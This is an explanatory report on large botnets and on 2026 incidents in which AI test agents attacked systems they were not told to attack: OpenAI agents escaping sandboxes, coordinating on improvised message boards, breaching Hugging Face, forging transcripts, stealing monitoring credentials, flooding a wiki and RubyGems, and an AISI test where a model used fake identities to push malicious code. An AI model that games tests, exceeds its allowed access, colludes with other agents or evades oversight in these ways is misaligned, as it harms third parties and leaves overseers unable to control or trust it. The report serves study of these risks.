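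On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department announced an operation against four botnets, Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), they had together hijacked more than three million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States. The botnets had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some of them to extort money. American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators.

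The reported losses were modest for botnets of this size. In March the department said some victims had lost tens of thousands of dollars. By May, when Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man, it said Kimwolf had cost some victims more than a million, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). Sources told KrebsOnSecurity that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. If the allegations are true, running one of the largest botnets on record did not require a government or a large criminal organisation.

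### Which defences worked

Seizing control servers cuts the operator off from the hijacked devices. It can also stop a botnet like Mirai from growing, because the malware relies on a central server to spread. But the devices stay infected, and an operator who can reach them again may regain control of the botnet. Before March 2026, unknown parties had taken down the domain names of Kimwolf's control servers at least three times. The operators responded by storing the servers' location on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can edit or delete.

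That is probably why the arrests mattered as well as the seizures. But other criminals can build new botnets from the same devices. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* that by September 2026 denial-of-service attacks had become less frequent, partly because of the police, but more intense. She attributes the change to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers.

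Internet providers can raise r or lower b by quarantining infected customers or blocking the traffic that spreads the malware. The evidence that this worked against Mirai is indirect but fairly strong. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 per cent at Telefónica Colombia and by 90 per cent at the Vietnamese provider VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that some operators had intervened, because such steep falls would be surprising if owners had only been restarting their cameras. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected within hours if its password wasn't changed.

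Repairs last longer. Deutsche Telekom could send a fix to its routers automatically, so its customers had to do very little. Many cheap cameras can't receive fixes automatically, and their owners may never learn that anything is wrong.

Since 29 April 2024, companies that sell connected consumer products in the United Kingdom have had to give each one a unique password or let the user set one. This rule would have blocked Mirai's original method on new devices, but it does not protect devices already in people's homes. Attackers also have other ways in, such as Kimwolf's route through proxy networks. In 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had already called random default passwords only a first step.

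A botnet with no central server is even harder to remove. The computers infected by Sality, which had been active since at least 2003, passed instructions directly to one another. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that American and European authorities broke it up only at the end of August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike had to work out in detail how the malware communicated, and then used that system to cut off more than 15,000 computers. So a botnet can last over 20 years without AI, though by the end Sality was less than a hundredth of the size of Kimwolf.

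### The damage a single update did

CrowdStrike itself had caused far more disruption than any of these botnets when it released a faulty update on 19 July 2024. The update crashed Windows computers and grounded flights. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, nearly three times as many devices as the four botnets of 2026 had hijacked. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could not stay on long enough to download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

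Nobody had taken control of the affected computers. The update did so much harm because airlines and hospitals relied on the computers it reached, whereas a botnet of television boxes can disrupt a hospital only by flooding its internet connection with traffic.

Even without AI, attackers can make hundreds of popular sites unreachable for much of a day, and a mistake at one supplier can stop millions of important computers at once. But the four botnets controlled only three million of the world's very roughly 20 billion connected devices, or about one in 7,000. An AI swarm that brought down a DNS provider for an afternoon would repeat what Mirai did in 2016. The damage Amodei warned of would be tens of times the losses that Parametrix estimated for the CrowdStrike outage.

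## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran commands on 41 of its servers, far fewer than the 600,000 devices in the Mirai botnet at its peak. But the agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while Mirai attacked targets that people chose.

Two reports from 26 August 2026 provide most of the evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, used the agents' messages and transcripts to reconstruct what the agents did and why. OpenAI's report concentrates on how the agents broke in and what the company missed.

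### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the test.

According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Some may be very hard, but others are impossible because the specified flaw gives no access to the flag. In one task, the flaw affected only output that the program immediately threw away. ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but Wijk and colleagues cite the developers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the 22 per cent of tasks that no model has solved, possibly because agents sometimes get the flag by another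 route.

The unsolved tasks led agents to look for help. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Most of the agents on the board ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. Some agents had enough computing budget to keep working for days. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board.

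### From a note in May to a message board in July

Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the agents shared a package server from which they could install approved software. They could also leave traces on this server that other agents could read, and OpenAI had not anticipated how they would use this ability.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note on the server asking for the file. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

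On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test. They also recognised that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until the agents' activity disabled the server on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, took the server offline and replaced it with a clean one on 6 July, which erased the message board.

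OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board within about a day. The board that became most important appeared at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had received the impossible task with the discarded output. It noticed that it could create folders on the server and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it named a folder with a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

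Replacing the server had removed the messages, but the model still tended to write them. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. New copies of the model could therefore rebuild the board without having read the old one.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never joined. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a version with safeguards.

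### Four days in July

Within hours of the main board appearing, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they spent several days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort.

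On 9 July the agents took over a sandbox that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal, which gave them freer access to the internet. PHASEONE10841 had also found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of earlier tests, and it asked on the board for login credentials. Another agent found some publicly exposed credentials on the morning of 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 sets of credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two.

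At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials made a Hugging Face server reveal internal files. It shared its discovery on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. At about 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. About 700 agents took part. That afternoon, the attack accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the board's messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

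In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They also copied some private data and four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed the code in one repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but the change never reached the version Hugging Face runs.

The agents had also installed a small, simple program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly checked for new commands. Mirai's operators controlled hijacked cameras in much the same way, so the agents were running something like a small botnet. The models stayed on OpenAI's computers, which supports the version of Amodei's warning in which agents on a few servers control many hijacked devices. However, 41 servers that belong to one company and do the same job are far easier to take over than millions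 of different devices.

The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process killed them, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them mistook the failed connections for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. Agents that cannot tell when defenders have locked them out would struggle to maintain a botnet.

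The agents' tools lasted longer inside OpenAI. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for the package server. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found the key and code for using it in files the earlier agents had left behind, and regained control of the server. Agents also broke into OpenAI's cloud systems that day and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

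That same tool had raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the test about five and a half hours later. It still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

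### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the main board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and the new agent became the main coordinator of the research into cheating. It divided other agents among three approaches: replacing the program under attack with an easier one, altering the transcripts, and interfering with the scorer.

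The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. But it was not in charge of the whole swarm. It played a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents took over the coordination and assigned participants to "lanes".

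The agents developed rules for sharing equipment. For example, an agent could veto a plan or ask the others to wait. Once, a file that several agents needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it because the rules allowed only the owner to do so. It announced a countdown and uploaded the file when no one objected, and the owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then treated their silence as consent.

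By 13 July, one agent had accidentally posted under another's name. In response, 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Working together let the agents do things that none could have done alone. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see what the scorer did next. Some agents therefore left scripts behind that would post to the board after their runs ended. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Even a much more skilful agent could not have learned this alone, because its run would have ended before the information arrived.

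The agents were better coordinated than a simple botnet, but far from acting as one. They had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. They also put a lot of effort into predicting when their sandboxes would restart, and one agent told the others to prepare for a wave of restarts that did not come when predicted. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

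### What "sacrifice" meant

Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, the agents had prepared easier versions of the programs they were meant to attack. To test whether the system would load an easier version if the original broke, an agent had to break the program it had been assigned. If no easier version loaded, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail its task.

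The coordinator asked some long-running agents to recruit volunteers, mostly agents with little computing budget left. One message approved an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". One agent volunteered, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would "save hundreds", and it eventually gave in. In an early experiment, a volunteer promised to report back and never did. Ten minutes later, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

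The agents used dramatic language, but they were giving up only the rest of their computing budget and a chance of passing the test, which many thought they had already lost. They called themselves "poisoned" because they had seen the calculated flag and expected the scorer to notice this in their transcripts. The model lost nothing when one of its copies stopped, since OpenAI could start another.

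The experiments still matter because the test scored each agent separately. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help others once it had lost its own chance to succeed, and even less reason to risk a chance it still had. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents shared useful discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and hardly any seemed to exploit the others' work without contributing. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, which fits the earlier finding that leading agents coordinate well with their own copies, though it does not explain why they did so here.

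### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence about motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. Wijk and colleagues had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
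| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The software classified about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's report emphasizes theft of the answers more, but the agents could already calculate the flags, so the investigators' explanation is more convincing for most of them. Many joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help, hoping to find something useful on Hugging Face's servers.

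Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. In the chains of thought in the August report, agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. This contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work to be cheating.

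### Agents with doubts, and the warning that never came

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third found it could send email from the hacked Modal sandbox and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a restricted dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

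Agents could use the board to restrain one another, but they mostly used it to encourage one another. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

No agent tried to warn a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, or that they had nobody to tell. OpenAI could make the second reason less likely by giving agents an obvious way to report problems. However, these agents had spent days finding routes to the internet and into other companies' systems but made no similar effort to find a person. Some raised their concerns on the board instead and treated the other agents as the authority.

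### How reliable the record is

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit OpenAI gave them a much larger set that covered just over 90 per cent. They discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which the investigation as first planned would have missed.

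Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

This weakens some findings more than others. The figures of about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files are fairly reliable, because they come from simple text searches of the message board and transcripts. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing. The claims about motives depend even more on Sol's judgement, and they also assume that a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour.

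Agents also falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain output that an agent faked or a command other than the one it ran. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a better forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the fake output in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

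OpenAI also decided which dates the outsiders could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledged that they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what happened on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's account is the main evidence on these questions. It contains enough embarrassing detail to be fairly credible, but nobody outside the company has checked all of it.

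In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside the test could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when they ran with the software and instructions that Codex customers get. This supports the objection that the attack is weak evidence of how released products behave. However, OpenAI stands to benefit from that result, and even a rare behaviour matters when a company runs enormous numbers of agents.

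The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack, so they never had to find their own. Rob Lee's argument that a provider can cut off a swarm therefore applied in full. The attack faded when many of the agents stopped on 12 July, but OpenAI did not stop them on purpose. OpenAI learned what the agents had done nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers.

### Rogue agents or negligence

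OpenAI's own report contains a lot of evidence for Vishal Misra's explanation that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the model carried the habit over to unofficial channels. Training also rewarded some forms of cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over one training run, agents probed forbidden systems more and more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased sharply.

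However, OpenAI did not intend to reward any of this. The ExploitGym instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this limit at length before trying to get around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Misra's explanation describes how training can produce misalignment, so it is a poor argument that the agents were not misaligned. It also does not explain why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner.

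Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade has accused OpenAI of negligence, and the company's conduct supports the charge. OpenAI saw agents on a message board in May, let a suspicious run continue in June, and restarted its tests two days after discovering in July that agents had taken over the package server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also identifies serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

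The agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server, so installing updates promptly would not have contained them. But a company that tests how well models find flaws should expect them to find some in the sandbox. The on-call staff who let the June run continue could also have stopped it without understanding exactly how the agents had got so far.

Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity to attack, but not why hundreds of them took it, or why almost none were deterred by knowing that the target was out of bounds. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

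OpenAI also describes the attack as an outlier that could happen only because impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents coincided. That may be true of the attack as a whole, but the message boards were less unusual. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise boards since at least May, and outsiders have traced other agents to a German wiki.

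Whether the agents went "rogue" depends partly on what the word means. They knowingly broke the rules of their task and attacked a company that had no part in setting it, which is rogue behaviour in the ordinary sense. But the transcripts contain no sign of a plan for independence or a grudge against people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of what they did makes sense as an extreme attempt to do so.

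Ajeya Cotra finds that less reassuring. Speaking for herself rather than for the joint report, she felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or look up an answer. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Newer models might then join and help conceal it, while the company handed them more of its work and governments came to depend on them.

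Her reading takes into account how quickly agents had progressed from cheating alone to cheating in an organised group of hundreds, which the other two mostly leave out. The events of 19 July also resemble her first step, because a different model picked up the earlier agents' tools and agents obtained credentials for the system meant to detect them.

But "more than halfway" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Cotra is extrapolating from a single jump, and the remaining steps could be much harder. Future models would have to side with the hidden agents, and the company would have to miss them for months. In July the agents generated so much activity that they crashed a server, and a routine alert led to their discovery on the 19th. Cotra's scenario also depends on agents gaining control of an AI company, so it doesn't directly support the claim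 that a botnet could take over the internet.

Most worryingly, Cotra points out that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people. They made their forgeries to fool an automated scorer, and agents that wanted to deceive investigators could use similar techniques. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that system works only as long as agents keep writing down what they are about to do.

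## Agents traced by outsiders on a German wiki and in a software registry

Outside researchers have also traced OpenAI's agents to a nearly abandoned German wiki and to RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download Ruby code. In both cases they had only what the agents had left in public, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### An answer sheet on a dormant wiki

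DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts there since May. They counted about 18,000 posts when they included other sites.

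The agents had a timed research task, usually with five questions in a row, such as how many Americans smoked in 1990. An agent might get 16 minutes for the first question, then a 43-minute break in which it could search the web before receiving the next question, then only 65 seconds for each later question. An agent that had the next question in advance could use the break to find the answer, and many agents received questions that others had already answered.

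OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write on the wiki anyway, and used it to ask for answers, pool their results and give each other advice, some of it about getting around the sandbox's limits. One agent posted a method, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says the agents were probably taking a hacking test, but the questions they shared were about public data.

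Willison dates the first posts, which were lists of links, to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and began cleaning up. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, or one every 47 seconds. On 19 June they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Over the following days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026).

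The agents were posting pages faster than the volunteer moderator could delete them. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, probably because OpenAI, which ran the agents, intervened. Only a brief flurry followed on 1 and 2 July.

### How the researchers identified OpenAI

The agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but these are weak evidence of their origin because anyone can type a name and a model can be wrong about who made it. The researchers also found that 98.5 per cent of the edits on DSEwiki came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

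A better clue was that, within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for the tool ChatGPT uses to open web pages. An impostor could have asked ChatGPT to open the pages, but there were 380,901 such requests in June alone, which would be a huge effort for a hoax on a wiki hardly anyone read.

It was still unclear whether OpenAI or one of its customers was running the agents. The researchers thought a customer was unlikely, because six weeks of activity on this scale would have been expensive. They also could not find the questions in any public test, and OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried if a customer had been running them.

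The timing also pointed to OpenAI. People seem to have browsed the wiki from addresses registered to the company from 21 June, and the posts stopped a day later. The run could have ended on schedule, but that would be quite a coincidence.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed. It admitted that it had not disclosed this one and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour within weeks. But CTech noted that OpenAI did not immediately say what it knew about the agents' behaviour or why it had waited.

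OpenAI also disputed that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. Its objection is reasonable for most of the posts, because wikis are meant for visitors to edit, but less convincing for the agents that tried to attack the site or pose as its administrator.

The wiki's moderator was deleting the agents' posts from early June, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that nobody noticed until late August. If the researchers are right about the visits from OpenAI's addresses, some of the company's staff knew by 21 June, six days before their colleagues let the suspicious ExploitGym run continue.

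### Missing reasoning and an uncertain head count

Only OpenAI can see the agents' chains of thought, so outsiders cannot classify the agents' motives. A post asking for an answer shows what the agent wanted, but not whether it knew it was breaking a rule. The researchers could not even tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

The forensics firm Asymmetric Security later reported, on 1 October, that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites, using temporary email inboxes and private accounts, and had deleted records of what they did. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the firm also could not establish whether the agents were covering their tracks or working around the constraints of a test. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved routine research.

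Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents used the wiki. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these themselves. The true number could be lower if agents changed names, or higher if some shared a name or only read the posts. Many names included a date, but each agent had apparently been told a different, random date, so "OAIResearchMar26" may not have run in March.

The record is also incomplete, because the wiki does not reliably keep very short edits and some deleted pages are lost. The posts are good evidence that many agents cooperated, but little evidence of how much this improved their results. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) called the incident less severe than the Hugging Face attack but still worrying.

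### Volunteers look for more

The wiki report prompted volunteers to look for similar activity on other sites. Members of Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the activity had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers usually could not tell from the posts which company was running the agents.

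Fortune (2026) describes more than 100 messages that agents posted on simple text-sharing sites while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and left links there to help each other.

Agents also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. In the process, they wrote their searches for public FBI crime statistics, along with someone else's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

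Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a member of Swarmchasers, was the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems as well. A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can install.

### Four days without new accounts at RubyGems

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first of these packages to 5 May. Agents uploaded more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May, removed more than 500 packages by the next day and reopened registration on 16 May. According to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, existing users could install and publish packages throughout, and the attack did not compromise any existing package. Agents uploaded another 88 packages between late May and 18 June.

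At first, nobody publicly blamed OpenAI for the attack on RubyGems. Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*.

The purpose puzzled security companies, because many of the packages fetched documents that were already public. Xakep's *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026) lists meeting calendars and agendas from the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. The agents got RubyDoc.info, which automatically produces documentation for new packages, to run their code on its servers. They used these servers to fetch the documents, then published the results as new RubyGems packages.

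TechRadar asked in *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* why the agents did not just download the documents. The most likely explanation is that they had no ordinary internet access. OpenAI later said that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet", which is consistent with that explanation.

The agents also tried to steal API keys, the credentials that let programmers publish packages, through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. RubyGems confirmed to the researchers that this could have worked if a user with the right software version had logged in through the right server within an hour of the attack, but its team found no evidence that anyone had stolen keys this way. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports, citing Ruby Central, that the attempt failed. RubyGems' more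 cautious statement is safer, since Kitts and colleagues could not entirely rule out a theft.

### Linking the packages to OpenAI

Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave "oai" as the author. Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified them as entirely AI-generated. But a criminal could have used AI to write the packages and put OpenAI's initials on them.

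The similarities to the wiki agents are harder to dismiss. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that both groups accessed 49 of the same files. But that overlap comes from the June packages, and the uploads that forced RubyGems to close registration came in May. The May agents targeted different files, mostly from British councils.

The link to the May attack therefore depends more on how the agents worked. Like the wiki agents, they collected scattered public data and relied heavily on the same web-reading service. That service appears in 1,397 packages, nearly all of which must date from May because so few came later.

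Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similar files and methods the most convincing evidence. The timing supports this, since the wiki posts began on 24 May and an impostor could not have copied the methods from them two weeks earlier. But anyone can use the web-reading service, so its use alone would not have proved much.

The dates also suggest that several groups of OpenAI's agents were looking for places to write at about the same time, though they would be weak evidence by themselves. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the flood of packages began, and OpenAI dates the first note on its internal message board to 12 May.

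OpenAI largely settled the question within days of the report by saying that "our agents used the RubyGems platform" to do "benign tasks" and retrieve public information. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that the company was still investigating. DoNews noted the same day that RubyGems had not confirmed who was responsible. TechRadar gives the opposite impression because it mistakenly names RubyGems as the author of the researchers' report. RubyGems confirmed that the flaw was real, but this does not show who tried to exploit it.

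The company's statement is therefore the strongest confirmation of the attribution, but it covers only part of what the researchers alleged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, contrasts the claim that the tasks were benign with the accusation that the agents tried to steal keys. Both can be true, because an agent given a harmless task, such as looking up a council's calendar, could steal a password to complete it. One agent labelled its own code a "malicious crawler" in a comment. That suggests it had some idea of how the program would look to others, although a comment is much weaker evidence than a chain of thought.

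People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them of its role in the attack. Willison thinks either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Choosing not to tell them would be worse conduct, but being unable to find the attack would be more worrying for anyone who relies on AI companies to shut down a dangerous swarm.

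### Coordination on the wiki, harm at RubyGems

The wiki is much better evidence of coordination than the RubyGems packages. Agents on the wiki answered one another's questions, reported whether advice had worked and protected shared pages from deletion. Kitts and colleagues also call the RubyGems agents a swarm, citing the AI-written packages as evidence, but AI authorship doesn't show that many agents worked together. Some package names run in sequence, such as "oailm1" to "oailm9", and could come from a single agent that kept trying.

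The agents did more harm at RubyGems than on the wiki, where they mainly wasted a volunteer's time. At RubyGems they kept new users out for four days, made the security team work for hours and ran their own code on another service's servers. A stolen key might also have let them publish under a trusted programmer's name, and anyone who installed the package would then have run their code. This is a small version of the attacks on widely used software suppliers that Rahul Madduluri worries about.

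However, OffSeq found no confirmed evidence that the packages targeted RubyGems users, and neither group of agents is known to have built anything like a botnet.

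## How often agents have attacked systems nobody told them to attack

The attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems show that agents sometimes attack outsiders without being told to. They don't help much in estimating how often this happens, because that also requires knowing how many similar runs passed without trouble. That number is available for one series of British tests.

### Ten runs out of 122

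In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven advanced AI models in 122 runs on two practice networks. The agents had to break into simulated computers and retrieve a hidden flag. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

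In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI said that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on somebody being alert.

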